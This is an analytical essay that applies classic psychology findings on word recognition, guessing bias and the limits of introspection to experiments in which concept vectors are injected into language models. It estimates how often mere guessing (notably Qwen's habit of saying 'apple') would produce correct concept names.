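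In 1969 Catlin defended the theory that listeners guess words from fragments, arguing that Broadbent had ruled out only the version in which a fragment fits all the remaining words equally well. If listeners consider both how well each word fits and how common it is, they give much the same answers as listeners with lower thresholds for common words, and the pattern of errors may not distinguish the two. The data rule out pure guessing much more clearly.

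Morton's version of the test uses data from Brown and Rubenstein, who sorted 6,500 one-syllable words into 13 classes of 500 by frequency. They then played listeners 100 words from each class in noise. Morton gives every word in a class a strength *V*, which is higher for more common classes. Hearing a word multiplies its strength by *α*, which measures the evidence from the sound. The probability of an answer is its strength divided by the total strength of all answers, *T*. With *M* words in a class, this gives:

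P(correct) = αV / T

P(wrong word from the correct class) = (M − 1)V / T

Dividing the first equation by the second removes both *V* and *T*:

P(correct) = α / (M − 1) × P(wrong word from the correct class)

If the sound provides the same amount of evidence for common and rare words, *α* is the same in every class, and plotting correct answers against errors of this kind should give a straight line through zero. The data fell close to a straight line, although the line did not pass exactly through zero and may have curved slightly. In earlier work on the same data, Morton had rejected models that attributed the whole effect to response bias, and a model in which common words simply provided more evidence. Listeners' preferences differed between the classes, while the sound apparently provided the same amount of evidence in each.

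The preference and the evidence multiply, so a preference too weak to matter in blind guessing can have a large effect once there is some evidence. Suppose a common word has strength 10, a rare one has strength 1, and all other words have a combined strength of 5,000. Without any evidence, the listener names the common word 0.2% of the time and the rare one 0.02% of the time. If the sound multiplies the strength of the correct word by 1,000, the listener gets the common word right 67% of the time (10,000 out of 15,000) and the rare one 17% of the time (1,000 out of 6,000). The same preference gives the common word an advantage of less than a fifth of a percentage point without evidence and 50 points with it.

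The same reasoning applies to a model that names common concepts correctly more often than rare ones. A bias toward common words may explain the difference in accuracy, but the model could still be using real evidence in both cases. A direct steering effect would produce the same difference.

People combine expectations from context with evidence in a similar way. Rubenstein and Pollack gave people an incomplete sentence, asked them to guess the missing word, and then played the word in noise. For one set of sentences, 47% of people guessed the right word before hearing it. Morton estimated that in the loudest noise, 94% of these people then gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who had guessed a different word. His explanation is that giving an answer makes it easier to give again, which helps if the first guess was right and interferes if it was wrong.

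Later tests supported some predictions of the shifted criterion. O'Connor and Forster, in *Criterion bias and search sequence bias in word recognition*, asked people to decide whether strings of letters were words. People wrongly accepted "mohter", a misspelling of a common word, more often than "bohter", a misspelling of a less common one. They also made more mistakes with "dotcor" when "nurse" came before it. In both cases people were ready to accept the word despite the wrong spelling.

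### Is favouring common words a mistake?

A preference for common words sounds like a flaw, but it can be the best way to use weak evidence. Norris (2006), in *The Bayesian reader*, proposed that people recognize words as optimal decision makers would. MRC CBU, the research unit in Cambridge where Norris developed the model, introduces it by asking how a perfectly designed reader would behave if the eyes supplied only noisy evidence. Such a reader would use Bayes' rule, in which the probability of a word after a glimpse depends on two quantities:

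P(word | glimpse) ∝ P(glimpse | word) × P(word)

The first quantity on the right measures how well the glimpse fits the word. The second is the prior, which in this account comes from frequency and context (Goldwater, *Cognitive Modeling* lecture slides). Suppose a glimpse could have come from either of two words, one with a Zipf value of 5 and the other with a Zipf value of 3, so that the first is 100 times as common. Even if the glimpse fits the rare word ten times better, the odds are still ten to one in favour of the common word. A reader who says the common word will be right in about 91% of such cases, compared with 9% for a reader who relies on the glimpse alone.

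This makes the boundary between perceiving and guessing less sharp. A reader of this kind guesses in the sense that the prior influences every answer. But unlike the answers of Goldiamond and Hawkins's participants, who had only a prior, this reader's answers also depend on the glimpse.

Relying on word frequency is the best policy only when common words really are more likely to appear, as they are in ordinary reading. In Brown and Rubenstein's experiment they were not, because each class of 500 words, common or rare, supplied the same number of test words. A listener who had known this would have done better to ignore frequency. Listeners seem able to do so when they know the possible answers. Pollack, Rubenstein and Decker found that frequency had no measurable effect on how well people recognized words from a list they knew. Morton explains this by assuming that knowing the list lowers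 the threshold of every word on it to the same level. In Norris's account, the list would replace the everyday prior with one that treats every listed word as equally likely. A model in Lindsey's experiment has no information that xylophones and dirigibles are as likely as bread, so it has no reason to abandon its everyday prior.

### Making the guess worth the same

Giving people a short list of options limits their answers but also makes guessing easier. In Morton's model, the chance of choosing the correct word from *N* options that are equally attractive before any evidence is *α*/(*α* + *N* − 1). If the evidence makes the right word nine times as strong as any other (*α* = 9), people choose correctly 90% of the time with two options, but under 1% of the time with 1,000. A high score on a two-way choice may therefore reflect no more evidence than a score of about 1% on an open question.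 Morton tested the model on an experiment by Miller, Heise and Lichten, in which people heard words in noise from known lists of between 2 and 1,000. Accuracy fell somewhat more slowly with list length than the formula predicts, but the fit was reasonable.

Kempen, Hermans and colleagues (1969), in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*, suspected that the usual step-by-step procedure was creating the word-frequency effect. They replaced it with a temporal forced choice, in which people choose between successive displays instead of coming up with a word, so a tendency to say common words does not help them. The effect disappeared, and they concluded that it was entirely response bias. But this result does not show that people were purely guessing, because a lower threshold for common words is also a response bias, and its effect would also disappear in this test.

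Reicher designed the best-known forced-choice test of this kind to study how people recognize letters. Cattell had found in the 1880s that people can read more letters from a brief glimpse when the letters form words. Guessing could explain this, since a person who sees only "WOR" can work out that the last letter is probably "D" or "K". Reicher showed "WORD" for a moment, covered it with a pattern to stop further reading, and asked whether the last letter had been "D" or "K". Both letters complete a word, so the first three letters don't help people choose. On other trials he showed only the letter "D", or a meaningless string containing it, and offered the same two options. People chose correctly about 8 percentage points more often when the letter was part of a word than when it appeared alone.

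Reicher did not report any control for which of the two words was more common. This could matter, because someone who sees only "wor" and thinks "work" is the likelier word will choose K. Wheeler solved the problem by showing each word of a pair equally often. A person who can't see the last letter and chooses K 80% of the time would then be right on 80% of the trials with "work" and 20% of the trials with "word". That averages 50%, the same as chance, so the preference no longer raises the score.

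Wheeler found 48 four-letter words in which changing any one of the letters could form another word. "Read", for example, becomes "head", "road", "rend" or "real". Wheeler showed words and single letters to 36 participants, adjusting the exposure time for each person so that about 75% of answers would be correct. Participants chose the right letter in 76.1% of trials with words and 66.1% of trials with single letters, and 32 of the 36 did better on words.

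| Possible explanation | Wheeler's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two options interfere with seeing a single letter | Delay the options by one or two seconds | Words still ahead, 77.1% to 69.1% |
| A single letter is harder to locate | Always show it in the same place | Words still ahead |
| Attention goes to letters that distinguish a word from similar words | Test all four positions of the same word | Words still ahead |
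| People choose the letter that makes the more common word | Show both words of each pair | Words still ahead |
| Words are more familiar than single letters | Test "I" and "A", which are common words themselves | Letters in words still ahead, 79.3% to 65.6% |

Real words help people perceive or retain their letters in a way that guessing cannot explain, but the advantage depends on how people hold the stimulus in mind. Mezrich repeated the experiment and found an advantage for words of 6.1 percentage points, but when people had to say the stimulus aloud before the options appeared, they did better on single letters than on words.

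The forced choice and the experiments on word frequency test different things. The forced choice shows that people took in information about the letter, but not how much of an open answer comes from that information. A forced choice can control for a language model's preferences in the same way, as long as each option is the injected concept equally often.

### A million guesses with nothing to perceive

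In the late 1930s the radio maker Zenith, whose head, Eugene McDonald, believed in telepathy, sponsored a series of American network broadcasts that tested it on the public. According to *Radio*, a Time article from the period, ten "senders" sat in a secluded room in Chicago every Sunday night and concentrated on cards and vegetables selected by a roulette wheel, while listeners tried to pick up their thoughts. About 100,000 listeners sent in 1,250,000 replies, and the announcer told them that they were right remarkably often.

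The psychologist Louis Goodfellow, who helped run the tests, explained the successes in 1938 without telepathy. Most of the tests asked for a short series of two-way choices, such as circle or cross. Unlike a roulette wheel, people have a favourite first choice and avoid series that look too regular, such as five circles in a row or strict alternation. The audience did far better than chance when the wheel happened to produce a series that many people liked, and far worse when it produced an unpopular one.

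Five choices between two things can produce 32 different series, so if people guessed evenly, 3.1% of them would get any given series completely right. Suppose that 8% of listeners choose the same favourite series. If the wheel produces it, an audience of 100,000 will include 8,000 perfect answers instead of about 3,100. If the wheel produces a series that only 1% choose, there will be 1,000. A statistician who compares these numbers with independent guesses will find that chance alone would almost never produce them. The listeners' shared habits explain the difference, since nobody received any information in either case.

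Goodfellow could find these habits because the replies recorded what each listener had said, right or wrong. If listeners receive no information, they should choose their favourite series just as often whatever the wheel selects. If they do receive information, they should choose a series more often on the nights when it is the target. The number of correct answers on a single night isn't enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

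People can also make the opposite mistake and think they are guessing when they are not. Adams (1957) describes a 1939 study by Miller in which people looked into a mirror and tried to guess a geometric figure as if by telepathy. Miller was projecting the figures faintly onto the back of the mirror, and the participants used them to answer without realizing they were seeing anything.

### Many guesses at one target

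Shared habits do not raise the expected number of correct answers when the target is random. In the card tests that inspired the broadcasts, a pack of 25 cards contained five copies of each of five symbols. A person who says "circle" 25 times gets exactly five right, the same as the average for someone who varies the answers. The habits do change how much scores vary. When many people guess at the same target, they can all be right or wrong together, so the usual formulas for independent guesses do not apply.

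Thomas Greville published a correction for this in 1944. Greville worked out the variance for many people matching their guesses against a single shuffled pack. The calculation is simpler for one target chosen at random from *k* options. Let *N* people guess, and let *n*₁ to *n*ₖ be the number who choose each option. If the target is option 1, there are *n*₁ correct answers, if it is option 2 there are *n*₂, and so on. The average over all possible targets is *N*/*k*, and the variance is:

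variance = (n₁² + n₂² + … + nₖ²) / k − (N / k)²

Suppose that 1,000 listeners choose between a circle and a cross, and 700 choose the circle. They will give 700 correct answers if the target is a circle and 300 if it is a cross, an average of 500. Greville's formula gives a variance of 40,000, or a standard deviation of 200, whereas the standard deviation for 1,000 independent guesses would be only 15.8. Whenever the wheel selects a circle, the score of 700 is one standard deviation above average by Greville's method but nearly 13 by the ordinary calculation, which looks like overwhelming proof of telepathy.

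The correction can also lower the variance. If exactly 500 people choose each symbol, there are always 500 correct answers and the variance is zero. The variance depends on how the guesses are distributed, which the experimenter can see from the answers. With one target, the number of listeners hardly matters, because another 100,000 people with the same habits would add no new information about telepathy. More targets do help, because over 100 independent targets with the same preferences, the expected total is 50,000 correct answers with a standard deviation of 2,000, so the standard deviation falls from 40% of the expected total to 4%. Similarly, asking a model about one injected concept 1,000 times is not equivalent to asking it about 1,000 concepts.

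### Explaining one's own answers

People also guess about themselves. Nearly all the participants in Wheeler's experiment did better on words than on single letters, but only about half thought so afterwards. Of the three who did better on single letters, two thought they had done better on words, and the third did not know. In 1958 the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation flashed the message "Call Now" 352 times during a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice, and asked them to guess what it was. Telephone calls did not increase, but almost half of the roughly 500 viewers who wrote in said the message had made them hungry or thirsty. They probably expected this because of an earlier, invented story about hidden advertisements for popcorn and Coca-Cola.

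Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices, and that they explain their behaviour using general theories about what usually causes it. In one experiment, participants memorized pairs of words, some of which were meant to steer a later answer. People who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, such pairs raised the share of people who gave the intended answer from 10% to 20%. Participants could usually remember the pairs, but when asked why they had thought of Tide, they tended to say that it was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

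In another test, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but said they had chosen based on quality. When the experimenters asked whether position could have influenced them, nearly all said no.

To show where people's mistaken ideas about causes come from, Nisbett and Wilson compared them with the opinions of outsiders. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, participants read a job applicant's file and judged, for example, how likeable, flexible and intelligent she was. The experimenters varied whether the file said that she was attractive or that she had spilled coffee during the interview. Participants then said how much each detail had affected their judgments. People who had not read the file estimated how much such details would affect someone's judgment. The two groups' answers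 agreed closely. For most of the judgments, neither group's answers matched the real effects, which the experimenters found by comparing participants who had read different files. Both groups were fairly accurate about the effects on judgments of intelligence.

If an outsider who knows only the general situation can give the same explanation, the participant's report is no evidence of private access, even when it is correct, as it was for intelligence. The same comparison can provide a baseline for a language model's reports, with another model as the outsider.

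The main criticism, which Smith and Miller made in 1978, concerns how Nisbett and Wilson decided that a report was wrong. For example, the effect of the spilled coffee is a difference between the average judgments of two groups, but each participant belongs to only one group and never sees the comparison. Someone might correctly report that the coffee made no difference to their own judgment even if it influenced the average. The shopper in the stocking experiment may also have been right that, for example, the last pair felt softest, without knowing that its position had made it feel that way. Smith and Miller also objected that Nisbett and Wilson's theory is hard to refute, because a supporter can attribute any accurate report to the participant's general beliefs happening to be accurate. Other critics pointed out that many of the reports came after the event, when people may have forgotten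 what they were thinking, and argued that reports made during a task deserve more trust.

Nisbett and Wilson limited their claim to the causes of behaviour. They accepted that people know a great deal about the content of their minds, such as what they are paying attention to or feeling. A person who says "I was thinking about the ocean" is reporting content, while a person who says "I chose Tide because my mother uses it" is reporting a cause. A model that names an injected concept is doing something closer to reporting content, so the experiments on detergents and stockings give no direct reason to expect its report to be wrong. But if an outsider could have guessed "ocean" just as often, the report would still be weak evidence of introspective access.

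## What do models name when they get the concept wrong?

A correct name could come from access, a guess or a direct steering effect. A wrong name is easier to interpret. If an experimenter injects the vector for "dust" and the model reports a thought about apples, it has not read "dust" from its own state, and there is no obvious reason why the dust vector would promote "apple", so the model has probably guessed. A large collection of wrong names shows what a model tends to guess, just as the replies to the Zenith broadcasts showed which series the listeners preferred. The most detailed collection comes from the first experiment in Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*.

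### 821 concepts and two models

Lederman and Mahowald tested two very large open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They added 771 common English nouns to Lindsey's 50 concepts, choosing nouns that varied in concreteness and frequency. They took the frequencies from film and television subtitles, which may be why the list includes "homicide", "hostage", "sheriff" and "vampire"; it does not include "apple".

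The experiments used Lindsey's prompt and injected each concept at a range of layers and strengths. The strengths ran from 3.5 to 6 for Qwen and, in the main analysis, from 7 to 10 for Llama. At lower strengths, Llama claimed an injection in fewer than 25% of trials even at its best layer. At strength 11, almost all its answers were incoherent when the injection was at a late layer. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, graded whether each answer was coherent, whether it claimed an injection, and which concept it named. Each combination of layer and strength usually had 700 to 800 coherent answers.

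In a second condition, the model read a transcript of the same conversation between a researcher and "another AI model" and judged whether the other model had received an injection. The experimenters still injected the concept into the model doing the judging. If the vector only made the model more likely to talk about injections, it should also have claimed more often that the other model had received one. Qwen and Llama both claimed injections in themselves more often than in the other model, especially when the vector entered about a third of the way through the network (layers 25 to 35 in Qwen and 40 to 50 in Llama).

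Qwen named the right concept most often when it was injected at middle to late layers, for example in 10.5% of answers at layer 65. Llama named the right concept in 4.5% of answers at layer 50. At the early layers, where Qwen most clearly distinguished its own case from the other model's, it usually gave a wrong name, and nearly always the same one.

Qwen gave 4,733 wrong names, and 74.8% of them were "apple", although the experimenters had injected hundreds of different concepts. At layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 to 6, the share was above 85%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong name, but it made up only 21.3% of Llama's wrong names and exceeded 40% at few combinations of layer and strength.

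### Comparing the wrong names with word norms

Lederman and Mahowald used norms for concreteness, valence and frequency to compare the wrong names with the injected concepts. The wrong names were more concrete, more pleasant and more common. However, when three-quarters of the names are "apple", the average mostly reflects that one word. A model with no general tendency to name pleasant words would still seem to have one if the word it named most often happened to be pleasant.

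Leaving out "apple" makes the comparison more informative. The remaining wrong names had an average concreteness of 4.06 on the five-point scale, compared with 3.70 for the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald express the gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores (their pooled standard deviation):

d = (4.06 − 3.70) / standard deviation = 0.30

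A *d* of 0.30 implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen wrong name would be more concrete than a randomly chosen injected concept about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. So Qwen and Llama seem biased toward concrete words even apart from "apple", but the bias is weak, and knowing only that a word is concrete would help very little in predicting whether a model would guess it.

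The norm comparison and the count of "apple" errors use different subsets of the trials. For example, the comparison includes only names with ratings, but the error count does not require a rating. Subtracting the 3,540 "apple" errors from the number of rated trials would therefore not give the number of names used to calculate the 4.06. The trials also repeat concepts, so an ordinary significance test would overstate the certainty of *d*.

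The size of the difference also depends on the list of concepts. Lederman and Mahowald deliberately included abstract nouns such as "loyalty", "procedure" and "coincidence", which lowers the average concreteness of the injected concepts. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used only things that can be photographed, such as bicycles and penguins. A model with the same guessing habits would show little or no preference for concrete words on that list, and might even seem to prefer abstract ones. A researcher could measure the habit itself by comparing the wrong names with the same model's answers when nothing has been injected.

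### "Name a word"

Lederman and Mahowald ran part of this comparison. They gave both models 80 short requests without any injection and recorded the probability that the reply would begin with "apple".

| Request | Qwen: "apple" | Qwen: likeliest start | Llama: "apple" | Llama: likeliest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a fruit. | Over 99.8% | Apple | 1.6% | P |
| Name a word. | 96.9% | Apple | 0.01% | Cloud |
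| Say a word, any word. | 68.0% | Apple | Under 0.01% | N |
| Name a noun, any noun. | 35.2% | Apple | Under 0.01% | Mountain |
| Say a word. | 21.3% | Hello | 0.01% | Cloud |
| Pick a random word. | 2.4% | But | Under 0.01% | The |
| Name the first word that comes to mind. | 2.1% | Sun | 0.5% | Space |
| What word are you thinking of? | Under 0.01% | Hello | Under 0.01% | I |

Qwen seems to treat "apple" as the standard example of a word, giving it both when asked to "Name a word" and when it has to name a concept it cannot identify. Llama almost never answers "Name a word" with "apple" (0.01% of replies), yet "apple" is still its most common error (21.3% of wrong names). Lederman and Mahowald call this surprising and suggest that steering itself may favour "apple", or that the errors have a different cause from ordinary word preferences.

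One of their control questions gives some evidence that steering favours "apple", though only for Qwen. They asked both models 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions while injecting ten concepts, including "effect", "statement" and "editor" for Qwen. Without an injection, Qwen answered "no" when asked if it had a special interest in fruit. With one, it answered "yes" in 22.7% of trials, although none of the ten concepts is related to fruit. For most of the other questions it normally answered "no" to, the rate of "yes" answers stayed below 1%. Llama answered "yes" to the fruit question in only 0.7% of trials, so this control does not explain why Llama names "apple".

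The choice of requests may explain part of the puzzle. Small changes in wording matter a great deal, and even Qwen goes from 96.9% for "Name a word" to 2.1% for "Name the first word that comes to mind". Llama begins with "apple" 88.5% of the time when the prompt is "A fruit:" but 1.6% of the time for "Name a fruit." A model's guessing prior therefore depends on the exact words before the guess, so a researcher can't measure it once and use it everywhere. In an injection experiment, those words are something like "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about".

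The probes also record only the first token of the reply. "What word are you thinking of?" is probably the request closest to the question about injected thoughts, but Llama's reply to it begins with "I", presumably the start of a sentence that names the word later. Llama could be very likely to end such a sentence with "apple" and still score almost zero on this test. Its "P" and "N" may also be the beginnings of longer words.

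Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came closer to the right conditions with Gemma 3 27B. They compared the model's activations just before it answered "yes" and just before it answered "no" to the question about an injected thought, and used the difference as a steering vector. Adding this vector made the model more likely to report an injection without giving it any particular concept. With their standard prompt, the vector added, and no concept injected, the model reported an injected thought in 83% of trials, and the names it gave included "apple" and "happiness". People rate "happiness" as an abstract word, so a preference for concrete words would not predict it, though a preference for pleasant words might.

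A version of Claude Opus 4 also named "apple" on sham trials, so the word has now appeared as a false or mistaken report in models from four companies. The simplest explanation is that all four learned from similar text, in which the apple is a stock example of a fruit, a noun and a word beginning with A. Norms of typicality and age of acquisition would show "apple" to be typical and learned early, but the same would be true of many other words, and neither kind of norm predicts that Qwen would name this one three times out of four.

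### The grader removed the related names

Lederman and Mahowald call detection "content-agnostic", meaning that the model detects that something happened but not what. Part of their evidence is that the wrong names seem unrelated to the injected concepts. We would expect someone who had seen part of a word, or dimly sensed its meaning, to make mistakes that resemble it, as Savin's listeners did.

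The grading method largely guarantees that wrong answers look unrelated to the injected concept. Claude 3 Haiku graded the answers, with instructions to be very lenient and accept anything in the same area of meaning. "Cold" counted as correct for "snow", "weather" for "lightning" and "hamburger" for "food". An answer counted as wrong only if it had no connection in meaning to the injected concept.

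Suppose a model could detect the general kind of thing that had been injected, but not the exact word. It would output "fruit" for "lemon", "cold" for "snow" and "money" for "salary", and "apple" whenever it detected nothing. The grader would mark the first three answers as correct, so every error would be "apple". A researcher who looked only at the errors might conclude that the model had no information about the injected concepts, even though it had partial information on many trials.

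But the leniency makes another of their results more convincing. Even with "cold" accepted for "snow", Qwen named the concept in at most 13.9% of usable answers at any layer. A stricter rule could only lower that figure. The low rate of correct names is therefore better evidence of poor identification than the kinds of wrong names it gave. Usable answers include those in which Qwen denied an injection, so it was more accurate when it claimed one.

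Haiku's grading instructions also used "apple" as the example of a wrong answer, and Haiku might occasionally have copied it when a reply was unclear. This can't account for much of the result, because Haiku graded both models with the same instructions but recorded "apple" for 74.8% of one model's errors and 21.3% of the other's. Qwen's replies to "Name a word", which involved no grader, also show a preference for "apple".

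A better method is to keep every name, measure how close it is in meaning to the injected concept, and then repeat the calculation with the concepts shuffled among the trials. If the real pairs are no closer than the shuffled ones, the names contain no information about the content, not even its general kind. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used a similar method, counting a name as a match if its meaning was closer to the injected concept than to any of the other 149 on the list. This method is lenient enough to accept "loyalty" for "dog". Qwen3-VL-8B detected most of the injections but gave a valid report with a matching name in only 4.7% of trials. So this smaller model often detected injections but gave almost no information about their content. For Gemma 3 27B, the same measure gave 34.7%, and 0% when the concepts were shuffled.

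### What "content-agnostic" can mean

The wrong names are consistent with a content-agnostic mechanism, but they would also be consistent with a model that has some information about the concept and a strong tendency to say "apple".

In Morton's model of word recognition, the evidence for a word multiplies its initial strength. Suppose Qwen, when asked to name a thought, starts with a 97% probability of "apple" and a 0.01% probability of "bread", and the injected vector makes "bread" 1,000 times stronger. Qwen would still answer "apple" about 88% of the time and "bread" only 9%, so almost all of its answers would suggest that its state contained no evidence for bread, when it contained a good deal. If Qwen always chose its most likely word, it would never answer "bread".

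Comparing Llama with Qwen partially tests this explanation. Llama guesses "apple" much less often, which leaves more room for other words, so the same amount of evidence should produce the correct name more often than in Qwen. Llama does not seem to name more concepts correctly, though the two models differ in many other ways, including the strengths and layers of the injections. In later experiments, Lederman and Mahowald found that correct names came later in the answer than "apple" did, and that correct names became much rarer when the injection stopped before the model began to write. Both results suggest that whatever produces the right name works separately from detection.

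Evidence from inside a model also suggests that detecting an injected concept is separate from naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced detection in Gemma 3 27B to two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something specific. The "gate" features promote the answer "no" by default. "Evidence carriers" in earlier layers respond to injected vectors and switch the gates off. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but all of them act on the same gates. By the time the signal reaches the gates, it may carry little information about which concept caused it, and naming depends mostly on other parts of the network in later layers.

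But detection depends heavily on the concept. Of the 500 concepts in that study, 242 were detected at least 32% of the time and 258 less often, and the concept vectors explained 44% of the variance in detection rates. Detection can thus be content-agnostic, in that the model doesn't report which concept is present, even though some concepts trigger it more easily than others.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in one model. When they added vectors to Gemma 3 27B while it was answering, it reported 44.7% of the concepts and none of the random vectors of the same relative size, so in that case it was not simply responding to any disturbance. When they added vectors at the positions where the model takes in an image, it reported an injection in 50% of trials with strong vectors made from text about a concept and in 49% with random vectors, and it never named the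 concept. Under strong disturbances it often reported seeing a cat in a blank picture, then named the injected thought as "curiosity" or "feline". It had apparently guessed an object and then chosen a thought to match.

In one case from the same experiments, the model had the content but did not report the injection. Gemma denied every injection when the prompt asked about injected thoughts before asking about the picture. Adding the vector that favours "yes" made it report 80% of them, and it named the right concept in 38.7% of trials. That vector contained no information about the individual concepts, so the information must have come from the injected vectors. This is evidence against a general claim that models detect injections without any usable content, though the injected vectors could still have produced the name by steering the output directly.

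*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters can identify concepts injected earlier in the conversation. The paper measures identification by mutual information, the number of bits that the named concept reveals about the injected one. A model that says "apple" on every trial scores zero however many injections it detects, because its answer never varies. With nine equally common concepts, perfect identification would score 3.17 bits. The model usually denied the injections in its written answers, but its intermediate layers contained a clear signal of them. When the prompt explained how a model might introspect, sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

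Given these results, content-agnostic detection is a good description of what Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-VL-8B usually report, but not of what Gemma 3 27B reports under its best conditions. When a model's guesses vary as little as Qwen's, any information about content is harder to find in them, so failing to find it is weaker evidence that the model has none than it would be for a model with more varied guesses.

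### Do the models know that something was injected?

The other half of the hypothesis is that models do detect the injection. In the first version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald argued that models do this by "direct access" to their internal state. Their evidence was the comparison with the other model, since a model that reasoned only from the prompt should have judged both cases alike.

Lederman and Mahowald withdrew this interpretation in the second version of their paper. The prompt about the other model was much longer because it contained a whole transcript. To test whether length mattered, they showed Qwen the same transcript but told it that the conversation was its own. Detection at early layers dropped to about the level for the other model, so the gap seemed to come from the longer prompt rather than from a difference between judging itself and judging another model. They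 then wrote a short prompt about another model called "Chat". Qwen claimed far more injections for Chat than it had with the long transcript, though often still fewer than for itself. They say this remaining gap favours direct access, but the results depend too much on the wording for them to be confident. They still hold that detection is content-agnostic.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether models detect injections specifically. An injection makes a model's state unusual, so a model that detects only that something is odd will do as well as one that detects the injection. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt describing the model as obsessed with some concept and wanting to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these trials as injections too. When the options were an injection, a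 manipulation of the prompt and neither, Llama performed near chance and tended to answer "injection", while Qwen tended to answer "neither". Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two manipulations apart.

Lederman and Mahowald separate detecting a concept from naming it, and Singh and colleagues present their own argument, about what detection consists of, as a companion to that work. If the models detect only that something is odd, it is unsurprising that they have to guess the concept. But Singh and colleagues also point out that a system could represent the content of its state correctly without identifying where it came from. A model that confuses an injection with a strange prompt may therefore still have information about the concept.

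Smaller models may not detect anything. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters and asked the models whether their computation had changed. Given one altered and one unaltered trial, their answers would have identified the altered one 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A simple classifier using the activations of two of the models recognized the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, so those activations contained information that the models' answers did not reflect. If such a model says "yes" and names a concept, neither the "yes" nor the concept is evidence about its state.

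A network may also carry a signal that something has changed very easily. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences while a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model was reading them, and trained a classifier to find the disturbed sentence from activations at the end of the prompt. Before the model was trained, when its weights were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.1% by chance. A network with random weights has not learned what bread or dust is, so it can register where a disturbance occurred without having any concept to name.

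## How many correct names would guessing alone produce?

A model that names 10% of the injected concepts has clearly done better than guessing if a guesser would score 1%, but not if a guesser would score 9%. The guesser's score depends on two sets of probabilities. Let *p(c)* be the share of trials on which the experimenter injects concept *c*, and let *g(c)* be the guessing prior for *c*. The expected hit rate is the sum of their products over every concept on the list:

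expected hit rate = Σ p(c) g(c)

If the experimenter injects bread on 2% of trials and the model guesses bread 5% of the time, bread adds 0.1 percentage points to the score.

### A favourite word does not raise the average

Most experimenters inject each of *N* concepts equally often. Then *p(c)* is always 1/*N*, and the expected hit rate is the share of guesses that are on the list, divided by *N*. If only the exact word counts, guessing can't average more than 1/*N*, however strongly the model prefers some words. On a list of 50 concepts that includes bread, a model that always says "bread" is right 2% of the time, and so is a model that picks each listed word equally often.

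The table compares the ceilings calculated from the formula with observed rates. The 29.7% is the average of nine rates that *Latent Introspection* reports separately.

| Experiment | Concepts | Ceiling for exact guesses | Observed correct names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | 50 | 2.0% | About 20%, related concepts accepted |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B | 150 | 0.7% | 31.3%, exact word |
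| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B, forced identification | 100 | 1.0% | 57.7%, related concepts accepted |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3-235B | 821 | 0.1% | At most 13.9%, related concepts accepted |
| *Latent Introspection*, Qwen 32B | 9 | 11.1% | 29.7%, choice from a list |

All five rates are well above the ceiling, but only the second and fifth rows compare like with like. For the other three, the formula has to count every guess the lenient grader would accept:

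expected hit rate = Σ p(c) × (probability of guessing any word accepted for c)

A guess can score far more than 1/*N* if the grader accepts it for many concepts. On sham trials, a version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes named "water", which is not on Lindsey's list. A generous grader might still accept it for oceans, fountains, aquariums, snow and frosts. A model that claimed an injection on every trial and always said "water" would then pass 10% of trials, half of Claude Opus 4.1's score.

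### "Apple" against 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald did not calculate a hit rate for guessing, but they published their list, so readers can check which guesses would have been correct. Neither "apple" nor "dog" is on it, so a model that always guessed one of them would never be right under exact matching. "Dog" was Qwen's second most common wrong name (6.0%) and Llama's third most common (5.0%).

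The list does include fruit, banana, cherry and lemon. If the grader accepted "apple" for these four, a model that always said "apple" would be right in 4 of 821 trials, or 0.49%. The grader may also have accepted "apple" for juice, trees, vegetables, salad, dessert, pumpkin, potato and peanut. That would bring the total to 12 trials, or 1.5%.

The models also guessed other words, so a full estimate needs the number of concepts each guess would match. On a strict count, "apple" might match four concepts, "dog" one (puppy) and every other guess five. On a generous count, "apple" might match 12, "dog" 16 (the animals from buffalo to whale) and every other guess 20. The five and 20 are invented. If we weight these matches by how often each model gave each wrong name, Qwen's guesses would be right 0.49% of the time on the strict count and 1.7% on the generous one. For Llama, which said "apple"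 less often, the figures are 0.56% and 2.2%.

These are rates per guess, but the observed rates are shares of all usable answers. To give both the same denominator, the table shows the guessing rate multiplied by the share of usable answers that claimed an injection.

| Model and layer | Claimed an injection | Correct by guessing, strict count | Correct by guessing, generous count | Observed correct |
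|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 70 | At most 53.9% | At most 0.26% | At most 0.90% | 13.9% |
| Qwen, layer 80 | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 1.3% |
| Llama, layer 30 | 31.7% | 0.18% | 0.70% | 12.9% |

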